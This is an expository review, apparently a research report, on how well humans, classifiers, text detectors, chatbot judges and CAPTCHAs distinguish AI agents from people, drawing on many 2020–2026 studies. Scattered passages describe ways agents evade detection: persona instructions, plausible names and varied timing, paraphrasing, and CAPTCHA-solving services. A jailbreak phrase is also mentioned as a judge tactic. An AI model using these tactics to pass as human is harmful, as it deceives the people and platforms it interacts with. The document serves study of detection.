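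Among the 349 participants who could be compared, the correlation between AI literacy and individual d-prime was 0.075, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that people were uniformly bad at the task and that the average hid no group of skilled detectors. Their data can't fully support this, because each participant judged only two teammates. An individual's d-prime is therefore mostly noise, and a real skill would be hard to detect. Jones and Bergen, whose judges made four choices each, also found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often, though neither experiment set out to recruit experts.

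Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, report nearly identical rates: participants correctly identified 30.8% of AI teammates and mistook 27.6% of human teammates for AI. The paper evidently describes the same experiment, since the tasks, display names, timing rules, number of pilot participants and their average rating of the agents all match, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. It adds that the data come from August and September 2025 and that most participants lived in Europe or Africa.

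### Why the usual cues mislead

The conversations in Yan's experiment contained plenty of evidence about which member of each group was the AI. The researchers took 149 groups of two people and one agent, and trained a statistical classifier on simple features of each member's messages, such as vocabulary, tone and reply times. On groups kept out of its training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.983. When used to pick the member most likely to be the AI in each group, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Removing the timing information made no real difference.

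Agents used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of") than people did, and had a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Few people notice how often someone uses function words, and hardly anyone could count them during a live chat.

Participants relied on poor cues. They were more likely to call a teammate AI if the replies came quickly, but speed didn't reliably separate agents from people in the mixed groups, and across all groups the agents were slower. They were less likely to call a teammate AI if the teammate wrote in a conversational style, but by the same measure of style, the agents were considerably more conversational than the people. Participants who wrongly called someone an AI often mentioned speed, repetition or a scripted feel, all of which people also show when they are busy or don't care much about the task.

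The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of these particular agents, while the human participants had never knowingly met one. Software without that training may do no better than people, and the seven chatbot judges Agarwal describes found hardly any of the AI participants. The next section covers whether a trained classifier still works on agents its makers have never seen.

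Judges in the Turing test had similar trouble, even though they could ask whatever they liked. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about such experiences. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the other party's writing style or the flow of the conversation, though some cited only intuition.

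Judges' expectations of AI also misled them. ELIZA can do little more than turn a person's statements into questions, yet nearly a quarter of judges in the five-minute games thought it was the human. Some chose it because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to sound like a modern, polite assistant.

The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried this, and that those who did may have been better judges anyway. These tactics are also hard to use in ordinary life, because a person who tries them on every new contact on a dating site or in a customer-service chat will confuse or offend the humans they were hoping to find.

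Correct spelling can also lead people to mistake a human for an AI agent. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan et al., 2026), middle-school children played a chat game in which they voted to remove AI agents posing as members of their group. Some children voted out classmates who spelled and punctuated correctly. "Kids don't use grammar when typing," one explained. Another child removed two humans in the first game, one for spamming and the other for talking like an AI. The agents had instructions to copy the slang and spelling habits of the children they were imitating. This kind of cue becomes less reliable over time, because an operator can remove it from an agent with one line of a prompt, while people who write carefully will still be accused.

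People also seem to expect bots to be unpleasant. The evidence comes from two games run by Surfshark, which sells privacy and security software and benefits when people worry about bots. In the later game, 1,722 players looked for AI-written comments on social media. *“SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과* ("The friendlier an AI bot on social media, the harder it is to recognise"; Kim, 2026) reports that they found 50.2% of the hostile bots but only 38% of the friendly, reasonable ones. Surfshark's head of research told the newspaper that agreeable accounts are more useful in a manipulation campaign because they can make a minority opinion look like a majority one.

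The earlier game had 710 players, many of them visitors to an exhibition at Milan Design Week. Each had two minutes to find ten bot comments in an imitation comment section. On average they found 58% of the bots, and 66% of their accusations were right. The 66% is precision, though Surfshark calls it "accuracy", and it doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which also depends on the number of human comments. A typical player made about nine accusations, three of them wrong, which would be a false-alarm rate of 30% if the section held ten human comments and 10% if it held thirty.

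Players found 71% of the bots in a discussion of data centres but only 49% in one about women's rights. Surfshark attributes the difference to emotion, which may be right, but the comments also differed, and the bots' comments on women's rights may just have been better written. Players of both games knew there were bots to find and could not reply to the comments, so the results provide little evidence of how well people detect bots in conversation.

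### Voice and video

Speech gives a judge more clues than text does. *Human or Machine* (2026) applied the Turing test to speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud, and none passed. The study also tested synthetic speech that followed scripts very close to real conversations. Judges took this speech for human more often than they did most of the systems, but less often than they did real people. So the systems failed partly because their voices sounded artificial and partly because of how they conversed. They had trouble understanding speech, reasoning about the conversation and sounding right for their role.

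Younger judges did better than older ones, which the researchers think may be because they have had more exposure to AI. Younger players also did better in Surfshark's earlier game and slightly better in AI21 Labs' game, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age. *Human or Machine* also suggests that speech systems may become less likely to pass as human as the public gets used to them. This would happen only if listeners learned faster than the systems improved.

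A result from October 2026 casts doubt on whether people can tell an AI agent from a person on a video call. Tavus, a US company that makes AI agents for video calls, tested its new model, Griffin-Lite, on 54 people in one-minute calls, and 26 of them (48%) thought they were talking to a real person. Only 2.4% had thought so of its previous system, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026) ("AI passes the 'video Turing test' for the first time, fooling half of participants"). Although the test was small and run by the vendor, the increase is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 48% figure is less certain, because with 54 participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%.

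Tavus says that Griffin-Lite, which participants called human 48% of the time, is the first real-time video model to pass a video Turing test. In Turing's format, a judge compares a machine with a person, so a rate near 50% shows that the judge can't tell them apart. Participants in this test met one party at a time, so the 48% has to be compared with how often they would recognise a real human on the same kind of call. If they would call real people human only half the time, they were guessing, but if they would recognise 95% of real people, their d-prime was about 1.7, which is considerable skill. The calls also lasted only one minute. That may be enough for a scammer with a single urgent request, but a job interview or a date gives the other party much longer to notice something wrong.

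### Practice, warnings and longer contact

People who rely on bad cues might learn better ones, and the children's game offers some evidence that they can. In each game, three to five children chatted from separate laptops with one another and with an equal number of AI doubles. Each double had one child's name, hobbies and favourite animal. After every 100 seconds of chat, the children voted on whom to remove. At the end, they found out who had been human.

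On the first day, 79.3% of the children's votes went to AI agents. This rose to 86.7% on the second day, even though the researchers had since given the doubles more personal details and samples of each child's slang. The difference between the two averages could be chance ($p$ = 0.10), but the improvement was statistically significant in a fuller analysis of 215 individual votes. Two researchers who read the full transcripts at leisure scored about 92% for both days, so the second day's agents weren't easier to spot.

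The children stopped relying on style and started asking about things only someone in the room could know. One child asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat. The AI said six, though everyone in the room knew that only three of the six were human. The share of messages that exploited such gaps in the AI's knowledge rose from 3% to 15%.

The 87% figure is not a reliable estimate of how accurately trained people can identify AI agents. In a game with three children and three doubles, a child voting at random among the other five players would pick an AI 60% of the time in the first round. Each child could also recognise their own double immediately because it claimed to be them. Messages coordinating votes nearly doubled from the first day to the second, so some of the improvement may have come from better teamwork. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly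 old model, and their messages were on average four times as long as the children's.

The game suggests that training people to ask about shared surroundings might work. Such a question tests whether the other party has access to a particular fact, which better imitation of human style won't supply. The students in San Diego had a weaker version of the same advantage. But strangers who meet online often share no surroundings, and an agent with a search tool could look up a good deal about a campus. Schumacher and colleagues also cite Dugan and colleagues (2023), who asked people to mark the point where a text switched from human-written to machine-written. Their participants improved over time when they had an incentive to.

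Warnings alone seem to do little for accuracy. Turing-test judges know that exactly one of the two parties is a machine, and they still couldn't identify GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Yan's participants had no warning and did about equally badly. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a warning. But a warning that doesn't teach people what to look for will probably just make them quicker to suspect an agent, so they would catch more agents and also wrongly accuse more people.

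Even Yan asked participants directly, in a questionnaire, whether each teammate was an AI. They answered yes for 29% of teammates. In ordinary use nobody asks, and many people would finish the conversation without considering the question, so both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are probably lower than in the experiment. In the university's article, Jones concludes that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

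More time may help judges a little. LLaMa with its persona fooled 65% of Prolific judges in the five-minute games and 56% in the fifteen-minute games. ELIZA's rate fell similarly, from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance. Within the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better. Jones and Bergen suggest testing conversations of an hour or more, along with expert judges, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback.

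An hour is brief compared with a friendship or an online romance, in which an agent would have to stay consistent for weeks. The closest evidence is about people who already know the person an agent is imitating. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Shi and colleagues trained language models to imitate particular individuals. Close friends and family failed to identify the AI 44% of the time. The woman in the TikTok story, who thought she was chatting with her friend, was in a similar position, but nobody had asked her to look for an AI.

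## Can software tell from text and account history?

Software distinguishes machines from people very well when the accounts or texts resemble the examples it learned from, but often does little better than guessing when they don't. The evidence on accounts comes mostly from Twitter, now X, before AI agents were common. The evidence on text is newer, and the best text detectors make few errors.

### How an account classifier works

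An account classifier learns from accounts already labelled as bots or people. In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) explain how this works for Botometer, the Twitter tool they developed. People reviewed and labelled some of the accounts it learned from. Others were self-declared bots, fake followers bought from vendors, and celebrities.

The software turns each account into a list of numbers, called features. Botometer fetches an account's 200 latest tweets and the tweets that mention it, then calculates more than 1,000 features, such as the length of the screen name, the age of the account and the number of verbs in its tweets. It learns many rules from the labelled accounts, and each rule uses some of the features to classify an account as "bot" or "human". Botometer combines these results into a score between 0 and 1, and a researcher who needs a yes-or-no answer picks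 a threshold.

The chance that an account with a score of 0.7 is a bot also depends on the base rate, so it isn't necessarily 70%. The developers therefore offer a separate figure that includes an estimate of how common bots are on Twitter. In their example, 90% of the accounts that score above 0.96 are bots. The tutorial calls the other 10% "a false positive rate of 10%", but it is a share of the flagged accounts, which means the precision is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that the tool flags, and it could be far lower than 10%. The tool's users probably confuse the two rates too, since even its developers can.

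The developers repeatedly trained version 4 of Botometer on four-fifths of the labelled accounts and tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 0.99.

### The Botometer dispute

By 2020 Botometer was probably the most popular bot detector in social science. The Pew Research Center had used it with a bot-score threshold of 0.43 to estimate that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Another team had used a threshold of 0.76 to estimate that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots.

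Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on 4,134 accounts from five datasets. Four datasets contained accounts that a human would find easy to classify: 516 German and 502 US politicians with official accounts, 928 bots, most of which identified themselves as bots, and 27 German-language bots. The fifth, with 2,161 accounts, came from Botometer's makers, who had used it to train the tool. For three months in 2019, a script collected a new Botometer score for every account every day.

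The AUC was 0.85 for all the accounts together. It was 0.93 for telling US politicians from the self-declared bots, but only 0.77 for telling German politicians from the same bots. The researchers had used the Botometer score that leaves out language features, because those features work only in English, but the score was still less accurate for German speakers.

They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the share that Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter, and applied the German study's threshold of 0.76. Of the accounts that Botometer flagged, 41% were people, and it missed 80% of the bots. With German politicians and the self-declared bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were people, and it missed 90% of the bots. The false-alarm rates were quite low, at about 2.5% and 5.6% of people, but people far outnumbered the bots.

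The scores were also unstable. At the same threshold, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians changed category at least once during the three months, compared with 0.6% of US politicians. Two researchers who collected scores a few days apart could therefore publish somewhat different lists of bots, even if neither made a mistake.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. But when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged, they found one whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so Botometer had little data on them. The developers' tutorial later listed inactive accounts among the tool's weaknesses.

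The developers then added the politicians and bots that the critics had used to version 4's training data. This was sensible, but those accounts could no longer be used to test how Botometer performs on accounts it has never seen. Yang and colleagues also complained that some critics used small groups with high error rates to argue that no bot detector works. That complaint doesn't apply to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who wrote that Botometer could still be useful if researchers checked a sample of its classifications by hand.

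### What the classifiers had learned

A group at MIT came across a likely reason why a tool could do so well on its makers' data and so much worse elsewhere. Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* that the researchers wanted to follow harmful information on Twitter and first had to remove the bots. They downloaded a labelled dataset from Indiana University, where Botometer's makers keep their collection, and ran an ordinary machine learning model on it. The model was right 99% of the time. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," one of them said, but another dataset gave a similar result.

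*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays and Schutzman, 2023) reports that very simple rules did nearly as well as the best tools on most of the available datasets. For many of them, it was enough to check something like whether the account had ever "liked" a tweet. A model trained on one dataset sometimes did little better than guessing on another, and training on several datasets at once didn't solve the problem.

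High accuracy within a dataset may only reflect differences in how the bots and the people were collected. One of Botometer's datasets holds 17,882 spam bots and no people, and another holds 5,918 celebrities and no bots. A classifier can separate these two groups by learning what celebrities' accounts look like, but that doesn't help it tell bots from people who aren't famous.

An AI agent could easily evade the rules that worked on these datasets by giving itself a plausible name, liking some tweets and varying its timing.

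### Bots that adapt

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and software detected bots that had learned to avoid detection. The data came from an experiment on an imitation social network with 305 accounts, 80 of them bots. The bots promoted four political messages, such as support for a wealth tax. They had learned by trial and error when to post, follow, like or stay quiet, with rewards for winning followers and changing opinions, and penalties when the network's bot detector suspended them.

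The experiment recruited 225 people for five days, though only 86 took an active part. At the end of each day, participants reported accounts they suspected. The researchers combined these reports into a verdict, giving more weight to people who had been right more often. They also ran existing detectors, trained on older Twitter data, and asked several language models to classify the accounts.

| Judge | Trained on | Precision | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
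|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of participants | – | 67% | 51% | 23% |
| BotBuster | Twibot-20 | 56% | 60% | 49% |
| RFS | Twibot-20 | 49% | 65% | 71% |
| RFS | Caverlee-2011 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 49% | 48% | 51% |
| Mistral 24B | – | 51% | 95% | 95% |

La Gatta and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so those in the table are calculated from their other figures. These fit a test on 80 bots and the 86 active participants for the crowd, and on 80 bots and 76 people for the software. About half the tested accounts were bots, so a precision of around 50% is no better than random guessing. RFS flagged either everybody or a larger share of the people than of the bots. BotBuster was slightly better than chance, but its precision would fall to roughly 30% on the whole network, where 26% of accounts were bots.

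The comparison somewhat disadvantages RFS, because the bots had learned to evade a detector of the same design. It also overstates the crowd's performance, because the researchers calculated each participant's weight from the true labels, which a platform could get only by auditing its users' reports. When they instead counted every account with at least one report as a bot, precision fell to 57.5%, with a catch rate of 52.5%.

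The crowd missed bots mainly because participants either hadn't looked at them or hadn't thought them worth reporting. Participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those were bots. Several reports about the same account were stronger evidence than one. Of the accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with six of the seven reported four times.

Software did much better once the researchers retrained it on some of the experiment's own accounts. The best combination of models reached a precision of 83% while catching 68% of the bots, and adding the participants' reports raised precision to 87%. The experiment had so few accounts that this last gain means about three fewer people wrongly flagged. Retraining also requires labelled examples from the campaign, which a platform doesn't have when the campaign begins.

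### Detecting AI-written text

A platform can also analyse the wording of a text. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they tend to produce tokens that are likely to follow the text so far. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, and classify it as probably written by a model if it is unusually predictable.

DetectGPT, an open-source method, refines this by rewording a passage slightly many times and comparing the versions:

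$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x})$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the original passage, and $\tilde{x}$ is a reworded version. A model tends to choose wording near a peak of probability, so almost any change to its text makes it less likely, and the score is high. Changes to a person's text may make it more or less likely, so the score is nearer zero. Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled passages, much as Botometer learned from labelled accounts.

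*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source one based on RoBERTa. The texts varied in topic and length, and the AI texts came from different models. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one, and Pangram caught nearly all the AI text and flagged almost no human text. Pangram's results largely held up on passages shorter than 50 words and on text that had gone through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to hide its origin. The other detectors were less consistent in both cases. Many online comments are shorter than 50 words, so a detector's accuracy on short passages could determine whether it is useful on a social platform.

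Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing a detector by first setting the highest acceptable error rate. Of the four detectors, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably when false alarms were capped at 0.5%. Even at that cap, about a third of the flags would be wrong if only 1% of comments were AI-written.

Chat is harder to classify than finished prose because the turns are short and informal. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, with one conversation in each pair involving a person and the other an AI. GPTZero picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. It classified single conversations correctly only 77% of the time. Since half the conversations involved an AI, its rates of mistaking people for AI and AI for people must average about 23%, far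 above what a platform could accept for suspending accounts. DetectGPT, which used a small language model for its probabilities, was right in 46% of pairs, slightly below chance.

The 2025 and 2026 results don't contradict each other, because they come from different products tested on different kinds of text. Pangram's near-perfect figures may not hold for a five-minute chat full of slang.

Trained classifiers can also beat people at recognising AI output other than conversation. In *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга* ("Humanity failed the Turing test"), Antipov (2026) describes Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which people and AIs named the objects in a picture. Simple classifiers correctly identified 72% of the AI answers and 90% of the human ones, while human judges caught 63% of the AI answers. When people read chat transcripts, they caught 47% of the AI's lines and mistook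 34% of the human ones for AI.

### AI-written text and AI authors

Even a perfect text detector can't show whether a person or an agent runs an account, because people post AI-written text too. If agents run 1% of a platform's accounts and a fifth of the people on it post text that an AI wrote for them, the detector flags every agent and 20% of the people. Only about 5% of the flagged accounts are agents, even though the detector classified every text correctly.

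The reverse inference also fails, and not only for agents that just repost. GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, although it did well on every language model in the test. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than an AI detector. This limitation hardly matters for ELIZA, which fools few people, but it could matter for a new kind of model whose text has statistical patterns that are new to the detector.

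A text detector is most informative about the author where the rules forbid all AI help, as some survey companies' rules do. Elsewhere, AI-written text is at most a reason to look at the account more closely.

### Chatbots as judges

A platform could instead ask a chatbot to read a conversation or question a suspicious user. The paper *When machines judge humanness* describes the experiment that Agarwal reported, in which seven chatbots identified three AI participants across 98 tests. The judges included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before giving a verdict and a probability that the participant was human.

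Of the 238 tests, 98 had AI participants and 140 had human participants. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* ("AI fails the reverse Turing test"), reports that the humans were 20 members of the research group. The judges caught 6.1% of the AI participants that had only a short instruction to seem human and hide what they were. They caught none of those that had detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short answers and make occasional small mistakes.

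The chatbots tended to call everyone human, and they gave AI participants a higher average probability of being human (88%) than they gave the real people (78%). They therefore did worse than if they had stayed undecided. They were misled in much the same way as Jones and Bergen's human judges. The chatbots asked mostly about feelings, memories and behaviour, and based their verdicts on whether the personality seemed authentic and the emotions believable, both of which a language model with a good persona can imitate.

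AI judges also did badly with speech. In *Human or Machine*, nine models that process audio averaged 45% accuracy in classifying recorded dialogues, compared with 73% for people. The best model reached 63%. Several models classified most dialogues as human, while another classified most as machine, so a platform that switched models might trade one kind of error for the other.

Newer chatbots did much better on the paired transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench*. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 76%, compared with 40% for the much older GPT-3.5. Judges had to pick one transcript from each pair as the human's, which made the task easier in one respect because they could not call everybody human. The judges were also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training. An agent built on a model as recent as the judge could be harder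 to detect.

The persona remained the main difficulty for the two chatbots. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the AI in the transcript had no persona, but in only 59% when it played an introverted student. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, a drop similar to the human judges'. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, because a persona alters what a model says much more than it alters the statistics that GPTZero measures. Both chatbots were right every time when the AI was ELIZA. The chatbots and GPTZero make different enough errors that combining them might be more accurate than using either alone, and Hager and colleagues recommend testing this.

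Longer conversations didn't reliably help the software. A classifier that used only word frequencies was right in 47% of these pairs. The classifier that Yan and colleagues trained on simple features of group chats had worked very well, but the agents in those chats all followed similar instructions, which probably made them easier for the classifier to recognize.

### The theoretical limit

If AI writing keeps getting closer to human writing, detection must eventually fail, and how fast it fails can be calculated. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on detection that depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. It is 0 if people and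 machines write each possible text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

A detector's flagged texts are one such set. Its catch rate $c$ therefore can't exceed its false-alarm rate $f$ by more than TV:

$$c \le \min(f + \text{TV},\; 1)$$

If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human texts can catch at most 12% of machine texts, however clever its design. Adding up the highest possible catch rate at each false-alarm rate gives the limit on AUC:

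$$\text{AUC} \le \int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (f + \text{TV})\,df + \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing.

The proof holds for every detector but doesn't give the size of TV. Measured error rates can set a minimum for it. If a detector kept both errors under 1% on some collection of texts, TV for that collection would have to be at least 0.98. The AUC of 0.983 for Yan's classifier implies a TV of at least 0.82 for the group chats. Current AI text is therefore often far from the point where the limit would rule out accurate detection. TV also depends on more than the model. An operator can reduce it with a better prompt or by paraphrasing the output, and it is smaller for a one-line comment than for an essay because there is less text in which a difference could appear.

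Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text to go on. With several independent samples from the same source, the limit on its accuracy depends on the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections, which approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single texts. If an improved model halves that distance, a detector needs about four times as many posts.

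To see what this means for an account, suppose that some trait of style appears in 55% of an agent's posts and 45% of a person's, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1 for a single post. If the posts are independent, a detector that counts how many of them have the trait achieves the following:

| Posts examined | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
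| 365 | 0.997 |

If each account posts once a day for a year, flagging those with the trait in more than half their posts would catch about 97% of agents and wrongly flag about 3% of people. The trait is almost no help in judging a single comment.

A detector has to combine an account's posts sensibly, or having more of them can make its verdict less accurate. If a platform's text detector has a 0.5% false-alarm rate per post, and the platform flags an account as soon as any post tests positive, a person who posts daily has an 84% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year, assuming independent errors.

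Real posts are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because someone who writes like a machine today will probably do so tomorrow. Suppose the trait's frequency varies from person to person around the average of 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and varies just as much among agents around 55%. More posts then give a more precise estimate of each account's frequency, but the frequencies of people and agents overlap, so the AUC can never rise above 0.76. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples and found that a detector then needs more of them. No number is enough if the dependence comes from lasting differences between people that the detector can't separate from differences between people and agents.

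An operator can also keep each account's history short, for example by posting one comment from each of 365 new accounts. The platform could still pool the comments if it knew the accounts shared an operator, but it would have to establish that from something other than the text, such as the accounts' timing or their connections to the site.

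## Can websites tell from the browser and the visitor's behaviour?

In laboratory tests, software that watches how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse separates current AI agents from people almost without error, which most puzzles can no longer do. Commercial checks on live websites are much harder to assess, because the companies that sell them usually publish catch rates without measuring how many people the checks wrongly stop.

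### Puzzles, background scores and behavioural traces

The first tests were visible puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard for programs. The search engine AltaVista put distorted text on a web form in 1997, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000, according to Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026).

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, launched in 2018, scores visitors without giving them a puzzle. A script on the page gathers data about the visitor and obtains a short-lived code. The website's server sends this code to Google, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the visitor is probably a person, and Rijo says most sites set the cut-off at 0.5. Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, and the technology analysts AIMultiple say its documentation treats anything below 30 as a bot. A high score means human on both scales, so a site becomes stricter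 by raising its cut-off.

Some of the data behind these scores describes the visitor's equipment and connection, such as the browser, the device type and the reputation of the internet address. The rest describes the visitor's behaviour: the path of the pointer, the rhythm of scrolling and the timing of keystrokes.

Many sites combine a score with a puzzle. When a visitor ticks the "I'm not a robot" box in reCAPTCHA v2, Google runs a check in the background and shows an image puzzle only if the visitor seems suspicious. A person who is wrongly flagged can still get through by solving the puzzle. Most people lose only a few seconds this way, but those who can't do the puzzle, including some disabled users, are kept out of the site.

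### People and machines on CAPTCHAs

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) timed 1,000 paid participants on ten CAPTCHAs each, and compared them with solving programs described in earlier papers:

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: success | Programs: seconds | Programs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
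| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest | 28–30 | not measured | 5.3 | 96% |

The programs were more accurate than people wherever there are figures for both, although they were tested on different examples. The figures for distorted text probably understate people's accuracy, because the researchers had no answer key and instead counted how often participants who saw the same image typed the same thing. Ignoring capitalization raises the range from 50–84% to 73–93%.

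The checkbox row is the closest thing here to a false-alarm rate for Google's background check. The researchers were reasonably confident that all their participants were human, yet Google let only 85% of them through on a click when the site used the easy setting, and 71% on the hard setting. The rest got an image puzzle, which people fail about one time in five.

Success rates also leave out people who give up. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 participants (30%) quit before the end. They faced a series of CAPTCHAs for a small payment, so a customer who had to solve just one to buy something would probably quit less often.

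*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For 13 months, the University of California, Irvine put reCAPTCHA v2 on a page where more than 3,600 people, mostly students, created accounts or recovered passwords. In a survey afterwards, 40% called the image puzzles annoying, compared with under 10% for the checkbox. The researchers estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, or about six seconds per session. Because programs had defeated both the checkbox and the images by 2016, the researchers concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2.

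Those programs were built to solve CAPTCHAs, and general-purpose AI agents took longer to catch up. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of puzzles from 20 modern types, and every agent did far worse. By June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles from ten families on uncluttered pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.4 solved 70%. Opus's success rate fell to 79% when the page was full of distractions and to 62% on harder versions of the puzzles.

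*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a CAPTCHA defeating a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and it went back and forth over the same images until the puzzle expired. One transcript isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular puzzle.

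Designers have responded with puzzles about space. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, built 125 of them, to be solved by clicking and dragging. In one, the player has to get a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1%, taking 33 seconds each on average. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%. The researchers also counted how often each solved three different examples of the same puzzle. Used as a test for visitors, the puzzles would have these error rates:

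| Requirement | People wrongly stopped | GPT-6 Astra caught | Claude Opus 5.5 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve one puzzle | 5.9% | 25.9% | 34.7% |
| Solve three of the same type | 15.2% | 41.6% | 54.4% |

A single puzzle separates people from Astra with a d-prime of about 0.9. Requiring visitors to solve three catches more agents, but it wrongly stops more than twice as many people and takes everyone well over a minute and a half. Most sites instead let visitors try again after failing. Given three attempts, each at a puzzle drawn at random from the whole set, Astra would fail all three only about 2% of the time.

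The gap may also close quickly. Each puzzle is a program that can generate endless new examples, which prevents anyone from memorising the answers but also provides unlimited training data. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, the best open model they had tested.

Even a puzzle that no model could solve would let some agents through. Rijo reports that solving services charge as little as 50 cents per thousand image puzzles and use human workers where their software fails. When a worker solves the puzzle, the test correctly detects a person, but the visitor to the site is an agent.

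### What FP-Agent found

The best published results come from behavioural traces. *FP-Agent*, by Wang and colleagues, compared seven browsing agents with 56 students. The researchers ran each agent 1,000 times, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. The students supplied 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers described each session by 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest.

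They report F1 scores, which balance precision and catch rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}$$

A classifier scores well only if both are high, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also trained classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third.

| Features used | F1, same tasks | F1, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
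| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93–0.97 |

These scores cover eight categories, the seven agents and the students, so mistaking one agent for another counts as an error. Such errors explain most of the shortfall in the 0.82 score. Three of the agents, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, ran in browsers that looked identical on the same computer, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart. The students were easier to identify because none of their browsers matched an agent's. Wang and colleagues warn that this wouldn't hold in practice. An agent that runs in a customer's own browser can have the same browser and device details as the customer.

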